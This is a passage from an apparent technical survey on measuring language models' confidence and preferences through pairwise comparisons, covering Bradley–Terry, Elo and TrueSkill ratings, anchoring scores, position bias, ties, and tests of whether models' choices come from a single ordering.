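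Software fits the Bradley–Terry model by finding the scores that make the observed results most likely. If item 1 beats item 2 every time, no set of scores is best, because widening the gap between them always improves the fit. Shrivastava and colleagues add a penalty for extreme scores, which keeps the gap finite but makes its size depend partly on the penalty. The gap between two scores measures how consistently the model chooses one item over the other, which may differ from how much more confident it is in that item.

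Elo rating, which comes from chess, updates the scores after every match. All items start with the same score, such as 1,000. When item w beats item l, the algorithm first calculates how likely that result was:

P(w wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_l − S_w)/400))

It then adds K × (1 − P) to the winner's score and subtracts the same amount from the loser's, so a surprising result moves the scores further. (An equation in Shrivastava and colleagues' text reverses the sign of the score difference, but their algorithm has it as above.) Elo's formula for P is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts between the two with Elo = 1500 + (400/ln 10) × u, which gives scores of 1,888, 1,647 and 1,500 for the three items in the example.

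Elo scores can depend on the order of the matches, as *SciArena* (2025) notes, whereas Bradley–Terry fits all the results at once. The size of this effect depends on K. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) uses a K of 32, while Shrivastava and colleagues use 400 both for K and for the scale in the formula. Suppose two questions start with equal scores and each beats the other once. Bradley–Terry scores them equally, but Elo with a K of 32 puts the later winner a negligible 3 points ahead. With a K of 400, the lead is 327 points, and the formula gives the later winner an 87% chance of winning again.

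TrueSkill represents each item's score as a normal distribution, whose mean μ is the best estimate and whose standard deviation σ is the uncertainty about it. It assumes that an item's performance in a match is its score plus random noise with standard deviation β. Ignoring draws, the chance that i beats j is:

P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(2β² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) lists the default settings, which start every item at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3. If two new items are compared, the winner's mean rises to about 29.4, the loser's falls to about 20.6, and both standard deviations shrink from 8.3 to 7.2. Later comparisons change the scores less because the scores are less uncertain.

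TrueSkill scores also depend on the order of the matches. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) had four language models compare 861 pairs of hedging phrases, ten times each, then ran TrueSkill on the results in ten random orders and averaged the scores.

### Anchoring the scores

Bradley–Terry and Elo predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. The scores of 2.23, 0.85 and 0 could therefore belong to three answers that are all probably right or all probably wrong. Researchers often set one item's score to 0, or make all the scores sum to 0, but only by convention.

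Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest in each set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This preserves the ranking, but the results aren't probabilities. A model that answered all 250 questions correctly and with great confidence would still get a score of 0 on one of its answers.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) is an example of how this can mislead. The study gave six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and had them compare their confidence in pairs of questions. It rescaled the Elo and TrueSkill scores to run from 0 to 1, took their average as the model's "perceived performance", and subtracted the model's accuracy to measure overconfidence. But if the scores are spread symmetrically, the average is 0.5 for every model. A model with 30% accuracy will then seem overconfident by 20 points, and one with 80%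 accuracy will seem underconfident by 30, however confident they are. The study also found weaker models overconfident in their direct ratings, so that finding doesn't depend on the rescaling. But only the relative scores suggested that stronger models are underconfident, so that finding does depend on it.

Questions with known answers can be used to convert the scores into probabilities of being right. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) describes two established methods for doing this. Platt scaling uses graded questions to fit an S-shaped curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)), where p is the probability that an answer with score s is right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when the score is 1 and 80% when it is 2. Then a is about 0.98 and b about −0.58, and an ungraded answer with a score of 1.5 has a 71% chance of being right. Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never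 falls as the score rises. Both methods work only if the ungraded questions resemble the graded ones.

Lotteries with known odds can anchor the scores when nobody can grade the answers, as with claims about the distant future. The elicitor adds items such as "a ball drawn from an urn of 70 red and 30 blue balls is red" to the pool, and reads a claim's matching probability from the urns ranked just above and below it. The elicitor can also have the model compare urns with each other to check that it ranks known chances correctly.

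Anchoring scores to graded questions shows how often the model is right at a given score, while anchoring them to lotteries shows which known chance the model treats as equivalent. If answers that the model ranks equal to the 70-ball urn are right only 55% of the time, the model is overconfident.

### Results on five models

Shrivastava and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice question sets. The subjects included chemistry, medicine, law and common sense.

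Their main measure was selective-classification AUC, which shows how accurate a model would be if it could decline the questions it is least confident about. It is the average accuracy on the model's most confident answers, over every possible cut-off. Suppose a model answers four questions and gets one wrong. If it is least confident in the wrong answer, its accuracy on its top one, two, three and four answers is 100%, 100%, 100% and 75%, which averages 94%. If it is most confident in the wrong answer, the average is 48%.

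The table compares the relative method with a direct rating from 0 to 1 and with self-consistency, which samples 15 answers and ratings for each question and combines them into one answer and one score. The results are averages over the 14 sets, using the best of the three rating algorithms for each model and measure. AUROC is the measure of discrimination from the previous section.

| Model | AUC: direct | AUC: self-consistency | AUC: relative | AUROC: direct | AUROC: self-consistency | AUROC: relative |
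|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.872 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

On average, the relative method raised AUC by 3.5 percentage points over direct ratings and by 1.7 over self-consistency. Without Llama, the average gains fall to 2.9 and 0.9 points. The three rating algorithms gave similar results.

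The relative method's advantage over direct ratings is also clear in AUROC, but its advantage over self-consistency is not, since self-consistency has the higher AUROC for three of the five models. AUC and AUROC can disagree because AUC also rewards accuracy, and combining 15 samples can change the model's answer as well as its score. The relative method also had some help from answer keys, because where a dataset had at least 100 spare questions, Shrivastava and colleagues used 100 of them to choose the settings of the rating algorithms.

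Results varied widely by subject, which the averages do not show. On college chemistry, Llama's AUC was 0.486 with self-consistency and 0.751 with the relative method. On the three commonsense datasets, self-consistency beat all three versions of the relative method in 12 of 15 model-dataset combinations. On one of these datasets, CommonsenseQA, Llama's AUC was 0.920 with self-consistency and at most 0.870 with the relative method.

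Asking GPT-4o to explain each choice lowered its average AUC from 87.2% to 86.8%. The model sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested how much GPT-4o relied on seeing its own answers. When they removed the answers and asked it which question was more difficult, AUC fell from 87.2% to 81.9%. The wording of the prompt also changed, so the missing answers may not explain the whole drop. Ranking questions by apparent difficulty still came within about two points of the 84.0% that GPT-4o achieved by rating its answers directly. A high confidence score may therefore partly reflect how easy a question looks.

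More comparisons increased the gain over self-consistency with the same number of model calls, though GPT-4o's gain did not grow from 10 to 15 calls. With 5, 10 and 15 calls per question, the gain was 2.2, 3.2 and 4.9 points for Llama and 0.9, 1.8 and 1.8 points for GPT-4o.

### Later tests and rival methods

Newer models have replaced all five, and comparisons may improve less on their direct ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest AUC with direct ratings and gained the least from comparisons. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering. In four of seven tests, their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did, whereas token probabilities had consistently done better in models without such reasoning.

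Later evidence on comparisons is mixed. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used event comparisons on pairs of short passages, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The model had to say which hypothesis was more probable given its premise. The researchers asked every question in both orders, counted a draw if the answer changed, and ranked the passages with TrueSkill. The rankings correlated less strongly with human probability judgements than direct ratings did, at 0.642 against 0.687 for one model and 0.699 against 0.741 for the other.

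Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of comparing unrelated passages. The models seemed to need about as much reasoning for a comparison as for a rating, although people often find comparisons easier. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o compared unrelated passages more accurately when the two human judgements were further apart. None of the passages in the main test clearly supported or clearly contradicted the hypothesis, so the human judgements were probably close for many of the pairs.

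*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* also describes an earlier test by Raina and Gales in which comparisons did better. For 658 reading-comprehension questions, pairwise comparisons of difficulty by ChatGPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.404 with actual difficulty, compared with 0.183 for absolute ratings. Neither study repeats the experiment of Shrivastava and colleagues, in which models compared their confidence in their own answers.

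Researchers can also use comparisons to train a confidence estimator, which then scores each new answer without further comparisons. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trained an estimator on about 5,000 pairs per dataset to predict when a language model's judgements would match people's. It distinguished matches from mismatches better than the model's stated confidence or the probability the model assigned to its judgement. Training the estimator requires examples of human judgements.

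### Reading token probabilities

Running a comparison ten times gives only a rough estimate of how often the model prefers each item. If the true rate is 80%, the estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Token probabilities, where available, give the rate directly.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, find the token that determines which option a model chooses and take the probability of each option at that position. They divide each option's probability by the sum for all the options, because the model also gives some probability to irrelevant tokens. If "1" has a probability of 0.72 and "2" has 0.18, the result for "1" is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80.

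Sun and Zhang prove that this measure, averaged over many runs, equals the rate at which the model chooses each option, provided the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The measure also varies less from run to run. In an experiment in which a model played consumers facing different prices, it gave accurate enough estimates with about a twentieth of the computation. Sun and Zhang call the measure "model belief" but take no position on whether language models have beliefs.

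If the model answers without reasoning first, every run gives the same probabilities, so one run is enough. If it reasons first, each run may reach a different conclusion. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* points out that the uncertainty is then spread over the whole chain of reasoning. For example, a model that argues for item 1 in eight of ten runs and for item 2 in the other two might be almost certain of its choice by the end of every run. The probability of item 1 in any single run would then be close to 0 or 1, and the researcher would need to average several runs to estimate the 80%.

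A model's token probabilities include any position bias. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) asks each two-option question twice, with the option letters swapped, and averages the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds in favour of item 1 are 1.5 when it is option A and 0.5 when it is option B. The bias towards A cancels out in the average, which is 1.0, or a probability of 0.73.

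A rating algorithm can use the corrected probabilities directly. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a "soft" form of the Bradley–Terry model that fits probabilities instead of wins and losses. A single reading of 0.80 for item 1 over item 2 takes the place of 8 wins in 10 comparisons.

### Recovering a whole distribution

Event comparisons can also show how a subject spreads belief over many possibilities. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) had Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, make 220 pairwise comparisons of possible houses in California, each described by eight features such as the number of rooms. They used its choices to estimate a probability density, which is higher for combinations of features that the subject finds more plausible.

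They assume that choices follow a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which an option's strength depends on its density p and on a noise level s:

P(x beats y) = p(x)^(1/s) / (p(x)^(1/s) + p(y)^(1/s))

This removes the problem of the arbitrary constant, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. If items 1, 2 and 3 in the earlier example were the only possible outcomes, and s were 1, their strengths of 28, 7 and 3 would give probabilities of 0.74, 0.18 and 0.08.

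But the result depends on s, which can't be inferred from the choices. If a subject picks x over y 80% of the time, x is four times as probable as y when s is 1, twice as probable when s is 0.5, and 16 times as probable when s is 2. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that exact recovery requires knowing the type and level of noise, and they treat both as known.

Suppose the pairs are drawn evenly from all the possibilities. The winners cluster where the subject's belief density is high, but less sharply than the density itself, because an implausible option sometimes beats an even less plausible one. Mikkola and colleagues prove that, at every point, the slope of the log belief density is a positive multiple of the slope of the log density of winners. They also derive a formula for this multiple, which varies from point to point. They train a diffusion model, a neural network that generates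 samples by gradually removing noise, on the winners and losers, and then use the estimated multiple to sharpen its output.

The density elicited from Claude 3 Haiku resembled real Californian housing data, with similar shapes for median income and average number of rooms. But Mikkola and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable with fewer than about 100 comparisons per dimension, or 800 here. Below that number, it tends to produce bell-shaped curves whatever the subject believes. The resemblance is stronger evidence that the density matches the real housing data than that it describes the model's beliefs, because nobody has an independent record of those beliefs.

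### Ties

Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that future prompts could let a model say it is equally confident in two answers. The simplest way to score such a tie is as half a win for each item, as *Personalized Benchmarking* does with Elo. Other models give ties a probability of their own. In the Davidson model, which Fang and colleagues list among the extensions of Bradley–Terry, the chance of a tie is:

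P(tie) = ν√(sᵢsⱼ) / (sᵢ + sⱼ + ν√(sᵢsⱼ))

The number ν sets how common ties are overall. If ν is 1, two items of equal strength tie a third of the time, while items with strengths of 28 and 3 tie 23% of the time. The Rao–Kupper model instead assumes that a tie occurs when the difference between two items is too small for the subject to notice. In both models, ties are most common between items with equal scores, so frequent ties between two items make their estimated scores closer.

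Some researchers also record a tie when a model contradicts itself. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two texts expressed more certainty, with "No Clear Difference" as an option. They asked in both orders and counted a tie if the model chose different texts. A further check indicated that most of these pairs were best described as ties. In general, though, a model with a position bias can also reverse its choice when it can't compare the items.

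A tie doesn't show whether both items are good or both are bad. To separate the two cases, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained models on comparisons between two attempts at a mathematics problem, labelled "A is better", "B is better", "equally good" or "equally bad". A larger model produced the labels by judging each pair eight times, and they kept only pairs on which at least five judgements agreed. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 2.2 points higher on mathematics than with standard training, and 5.6 points higher on a measure of how well it declined unanswerable questions. They didn't test how much the separate labels for ties contributed.

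None of these models of ties represents incomparability. Carl, from the previous section, has probabilities for "a pause would lower the risk" that run from 0.45 to 0.65, so he can't rank this claim against lotteries with 50, 55 or 60 winning tickets out of 100. If the elicitor enters these answers as ties, the claim will get roughly the same score as the lottery with 55 winning tickets, as though Carl had a precise credence of about 0.55.

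When Carl compares two lotteries, he always prefers the one with more tickets. The tie models predict otherwise, because they assume that the chance of a tie depends only on the two items' scores. If the claim often ties with the lotteries of 50 and 60 tickets, these models predict that the lottery with 55 tickets will tie with those two just as often.

An elicitor can check for this by taking pairs whose scores are equally far apart and comparing how often claims tie with lotteries and how often lotteries tie with each other. If claims tie much more often, a single score per item doesn't describe the subject's answers. The cause could be incomparability, or the subject's judgements about claims may be less steady than those about known chances. Sweetening can help separate the two, as it did with Carl and Nora.

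## Do a model's choices come from a single ordering?

The rating algorithms in the previous section give each item one score. Anyone who uses them assumes that all of a model's answers come from one ordering of the items, with noise added. The software returns scores whether or not this is true, so the assumption needs a separate test. Most tests so far have used preferences rather than confidence. The results are relevant to confidence too, because researchers collect both through forced choices and fit the same statistical models to them. However, a language model could have one ordering for what is likely and several for what is desirable.

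### One scale for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each of 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times. They also presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

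They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which an item's utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution each time the item comes up. If item x has mean μₓ and standard deviation σₓ, the chance that x beats y is:

P(x beats y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

The formula resembles TrueSkill's, but here σ measures how much an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, whereas in TrueSkill it measures the researcher's uncertainty about a fixed score. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the software repeatedly chose new pairs of outcomes with close estimated means and few comparisons so far.

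The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained cycles, compared with the 25% expected if every choice were a coin toss. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also changed little when the researchers translated the prompts, reworded them or relabelled the options. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. A single ranking predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

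These figures are good evidence that one ranking predicts most winners. They are weaker evidence that the model's choices come from that ranking alone, because many pairs are easy. Many different orderings would correctly place a fall in global poverty above a kayak, for example. The accuracy figures also don't distinguish an item that wins 60% of the time from one that wins 95% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues treat the growing decisiveness of larger models as a sign of completeness, although their prompt only allowed models to choose one of the options. A model that has no basis for ranking the options can still be decisive by following a fixed rule. Hosseini and colleagues found that some models followed such a rule, comparing bundles of items by the best item in each. In a further test, two models still followed this rule when the researchers described a person's preferences in ordinary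 prose instead of symbols.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

A stricter test than looking for cycles uses the rates at which items win. Strong stochastic transitivity is the condition that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. A must then beat C at least 80% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the violation is 0.2. There is no cycle here, since A still usually beats C, so a search for cycles would miss it. (The Bradley–Terry model demands about 90%.)

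The condition holds whenever each item has one score and the noise is equal for all items. The chance that the higher-scoring item is chosen then depends only on the gap between the two scores, and never falls as the gap widens. If A scores above B and B scores above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A is at least as likely to be chosen over C as A is over B or B is over C.

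A single ordering can violate the condition when some items are noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −0.5, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, because the subject's view of C fluctuates more. A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time, which violates the condition by 0.23. Mazeika and colleagues give each item its own σ, so violations like this are consistent with their model. They would be evidence against the version in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which sets σ to 1 for every item. Neither version can produce a cycle in the underlying rates, because the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

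### How consistent orderings produce a cycle

Cycles can arise even if every answer comes from a consistent ordering, for example when a model picks one of three orderings at random, with equal probability, each time it answers.

| Ordering in use | Winner of A and B | Winner of B and C | Winner of C and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
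| Overall | A, two times in three | B, two times in three | C, two times in three |

A model that switches between several orderings may usually choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Condorcet described the same paradox for elections in 1785. A Bradley–Terry fit would give the three items equal scores and predict that each wins half the time. A researcher who saw only the scores would think the model was indifferent between all three, although none of its orderings contains a tie.

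Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a language model might absorb several orderings during training and answer from a different one each time. Its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible views, and the people who rate its answers later in training also disagree.

### Seven models and four tasks

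Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In each of four tasks, every model made forced choices between all pairs of 50 items. Two tasks were matters of taste or morality, in which the models chose the funnier of two jokes or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two were factual, in which they chose the US city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. The factual tasks are the closest to eliciting credences, because a model that picks Denver over Detroit has in effect chosen between the claims "Denver is larger" and "Detroit is larger".

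The researchers used four wordings of each prompt, showed every pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters. They ranked the items by average win rate and measured the average violation of strong stochastic transitivity across every set of three. Sampling noise alone produces some violations, so for a baseline they simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a fitted curve. The curve predicts one item's chance of beating another from the gap between their average win rates, and it could take any shape that never fell as the gap grew.

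The real answers violated the condition significantly more than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. The excess remained when the researchers analysed each wording and each presentation order separately, so it doesn't come from mixing prompts. Some violations were cycles. For example, when asked whom to sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

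Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each comparison, the mixture draws ordering k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then ignores the ordering and tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry model with that ordering's scores. Under ordering k, the chance that i beats j is therefore:

P(i beats j) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × (the Bradley–Terry probability)

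They added the coin toss because models often decline to choose in hard cases or say they are picking at random. If α is 0.2, even an item that is far ahead wins only 90% of the time.

They summarised each fit with an effective number of orderings, which is 1 when one ordering has all the weight and 3 when three share it equally. Human answers to the car dilemmas split into three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives 2.6. The table shows this number for the factual tasks, beside the excess violation in percentage points, which is the median over the separate combinations of wording and order.

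| Model | Cities: orderings | Cities: excess violation | Isotopes: orderings | Isotopes: excess violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.11 | 0.02 | 2.97 | not given |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.18 | 1.7 | 1.99 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.99 | 1.7 | 4.08 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 3.0 | 4.48 | 5.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.86 | 6.3 | 1.00 | 7.7 |

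One ordering was enough to account for the choices of both Gemma models on both tasks and of OLMo on isotopes, and it was nearly enough for Qwen 3.6 on cities. The remaining model and task pairs for these two tasks required about two to five orderings. On the other two tasks, the number of orderings ranged from 1.00 to 4.89.

The extra orderings on the city task mostly reflect confusion about particular cities. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st of the 50 cities in its main ordering, but third, almost level with New York, in two others with a combined weight of 41%. Qwen 2.5 had similar trouble with Louisville. A model with a single ordering doesn't necessarily know the answers. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge of half-lives have several orderings, while models without it have one uninformative ordering.

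The two halves of the table agree less well than the mixture theory predicts. OLMo had the largest excess violation of any model on isotopes, but the mixture fit found only one ordering there. A single Bradley–Terry ordering satisfies strong stochastic transitivity even with coin tosses added, so the fit doesn't explain OLMo's violations. Unequal noise could explain them, since OLMo's answers may be steady for some isotopes and erratic for others. Random utility models are guaranteed to satisfy the condition only if the noise is the same for every item, although Chawla and colleagues write that all such models satisfy it.

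Predictions on unseen pairs are a fairer test of whether the extra orderings are real. The mixture predicted these pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, and its advantage was largest on isotopes and the car dilemmas. On cities the gain was small or absent, even though the mixture had found more than two orderings for four of the seven models. The highest counts are the least certain, because on artificial data generated from a known number of orderings, the method recovered up to four well but did worse with five.

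Mazeika and colleagues' low rate of cycles is compatible with all this. Their largest models were much larger than these seven. Their outcomes also ranged from asteroid impacts to pet parrots, so a random triple rarely contained three outcomes that a model valued about equally.

### Correcting for position

Position bias can make a consistent model look inconsistent, so researchers correct for it before they look for cycles. *Who can we trust?* averages the chance of choosing an item when it comes first and the chance when it comes second:

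p′ = ½ × (p when first + p when second)

Suppose a model chooses the first option regardless of content 40% of the time, and otherwise chooses item i over item j 90% of the time. It will choose i in 94% of trials when i comes first and in 54% when i comes second. Averaging the two rates removes the effect of position but gives 74%, which understates the model's 90% preference for i. Averaging the log-odds instead, as described in the previous section, gives 81%, which is also too low.

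In general, if the model names the first option regardless with probability b and otherwise prefers i with probability q, the correction gives b/2 + (1 − b)q. This is the coin-toss formula in Chawla and colleagues' mixture, with b in place of α, so a researcher who pools both orders can't tell from the pooled choices whether the model habitually names the first option or tosses a coin.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit of picking the same letter in both orders as a way for models to express indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Across many models, averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new choices.

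The averaging turns "always A" into an even split, so it would help whether the model is indifferent, unable to compare the options, or following a habit when its preference is weak. The car example is a sweetening test with very large steps. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, it should take $3,100 in both orders. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and at $4,000, indifference would be a poor description of its choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes a simpler standard. An indifferent model with no position bias gives each label half of the probability, so a model that always answers "A" fails this standard.

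Correcting for position doesn't remove cycles. *Who can we trust?* had eight small models compare summaries, corrected the probabilities for position, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores once to the probabilities and once to only the winner of each comparison. For models with more cycles, using the winners generally produced better rankings than using the probabilities. When Qwen 2.5 7B judged how coherent the summaries were, its ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings using winners and 0.45 using probabilities. If no set of scores can match all the probabilities, using their exact values can make the ranking worse.

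### Ladders of better and better outcomes

A single ordering also has to extend to new items. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and by another model, then compared every step with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. If a model has one ordering with equal noise and prefers step 5 to step 4, step 5 should beat any outside statement at least as often as step 4 does.

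Averaged over 15 model configurations, models ranked the steps of a ladder against each other correctly 97.3% of the time. When they compared the steps with an outside statement instead, the steps' win rate rose or stayed level all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. This second average also includes a sixteenth configuration, an early-stage GLM-4.5 model, which scored lowest at 10.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest at 80.1%. Reasoning raised the score from 41.3% to 58.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 25.3% to 58.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano, but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for the finished version of GLM-4.5. Larger models did not reliably do better. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

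This measure is strict, because one dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If two neighbouring steps had true win rates of 50% and 60%, random variation over 20 independent trials of each would reverse their order about a fifth of the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes most of this randomness, so many of the dips probably come from the wording of the steps. The model that scored 10.1% is a special case because the researchers read its probabilities directly, and exact probabilities almost never tie, so even the slightest dip counts. Without that model, the average is 62.8%. The dips were also mostly small, since the best-fitting curve that never falls accounted for about 93% of the variation in win rates.

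The results therefore support a strong general tendency to favour better outcomes, with local reversals that a single ordering with equal noise can't explain. An elicitor could run the same test on confidence without anyone having to judge the ladders. "Copper will cost more than £2 a pound" must be at least as likely as "copper will cost more than £3 a pound", because the second claim entails the first. If the weaker claim is chosen over some unrelated claim less often than the stronger claim is chosen over that same claim, the comparisons don't come from one coherent set of credences.

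Numerical answers have a similar problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are £30 for one item and £20 for another, the person should pay at most £10 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers did not fit this pattern, and Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function represents them accurately.

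### What the scores mean when orderings are mixed

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a Bradley–Terry fit measures when the answers depend on something the researcher doesn't record, which the paper calls hidden context. This is usually a human rater's identity or aim in the paper, but it could equally be the ordering that a language model happens to use. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and evenly drawn pairs, the fitted scores rank items by their average win rate against all the others, known in voting theory as the Borda count.

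Average win rates can reverse a direct comparison. Suppose a model uses the ordering A, B, C 60% of the time and B, C, A 40% of the time:

- A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, an average of 60%.
- B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%.
- C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, an average of 20%.

The fit ranks B first, although the model picks A over B in most direct comparisons. Without C in the pool, A ranks first. Someone who reads the scores as confidence would conclude that the model is more confident in B than in A, or the reverse, depending on which other claims were in the pool.

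The scores also don't reflect how far apart two items are within each context. Suppose a model gives claim A a probability of 0.52 and claim B 0.50 in 60% of its runs, and gives them 0.10 and 0.80 in the rest. Its average probability is about 0.35 for A and 0.62 for B, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. To detect such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of scores for each item. Items whose position depends heavily on the context, as Denver's does for DeepSeek-R1, should have widely spread scores.

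When researchers draw some pairs more often than others, even the average win rate may not predict the ranking. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot pushing a cube, where the true probability of each outcome can be calculated. A judge said which of two described outcomes was closer to what had happened. When most pairs came from outcomes the model expected, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry ranking differed from the ranking by average win rate in 107 of 153 situations. Mazeika and colleagues' software also draws some pairs more often than others, so if their models do mix orderings, it is unclear what kind of average the utilities represent.

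Shi and colleagues also trained an accurate model on these comparisons, and the training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in the simulation. The judge picked whichever outcome was closer to the actual result, so an outcome could win without ever occurring. A training method that accounted for this rule produced almost no such shift from the same comparisons. A judge who picked the more likely outcome might also distort the model's probabilities less. Either way, an elicitor has to know the judge's criterion before turning scores into probabilities.

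### Is a mixture evidence of incomparability?

A mixture of orderings resembles a representor in that both are sets whose members can conflict. If some of DeepSeek-R1's orderings put Denver above Detroit and others put it below, one might say the model cannot rank the two.

A simpler reading is that the model's credences change between runs. In each run, it may be certain that Denver is huge or certain that it is small, depending on which association its reasoning retrieves. This would make the model unreliable rather than undecided, like a person who gives confident but opposite answers on different days. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a mixture of orderings from noise correlated across comparisons, and that nobody has confirmed the orderings by examining the models' reasoning or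 internal activity. A model might also compare different pairs on different grounds, such as fame for one pair of cities and area for the next, in which case it would have no complete ordering at any time.

The coin-toss term is no better as a sign of incomparability, because it applies equally to every pair in an ordering, whereas a subject with a representor is undecided only about some pairs. Carl, whose interval runs from 0.45 to 0.65, can't rank his claim against a lottery with 55 winning tickets out of 100, but he can easily rank it against one with 10 or 90. A constant rate of coin tosses therefore fits lapses, refusals and position bias better than it fits Carl's pattern of indecision.

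Sweetening can separate some of these cases. If a model draws a fresh credence from between 0.45 and 0.65 each time it answers, with every value equally likely, it will bet on the claim 75% of the time against a lottery with 50 winning tickets, 50% of the time against 55, and 25% of the time against 60. If Carl picks at random, he bets on the claim half the time against all three, so a steady decline suggests a shifting credence.

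An elicitor can also offer answers other than the options being compared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas with the answers "Equal" and "Depends" alongside the two actions, left those answers out of the rankings, and reported how often they occurred. Counting "Equal" and "Depends" separately would help distinguish indifference from incomparability, if the model uses them accurately.

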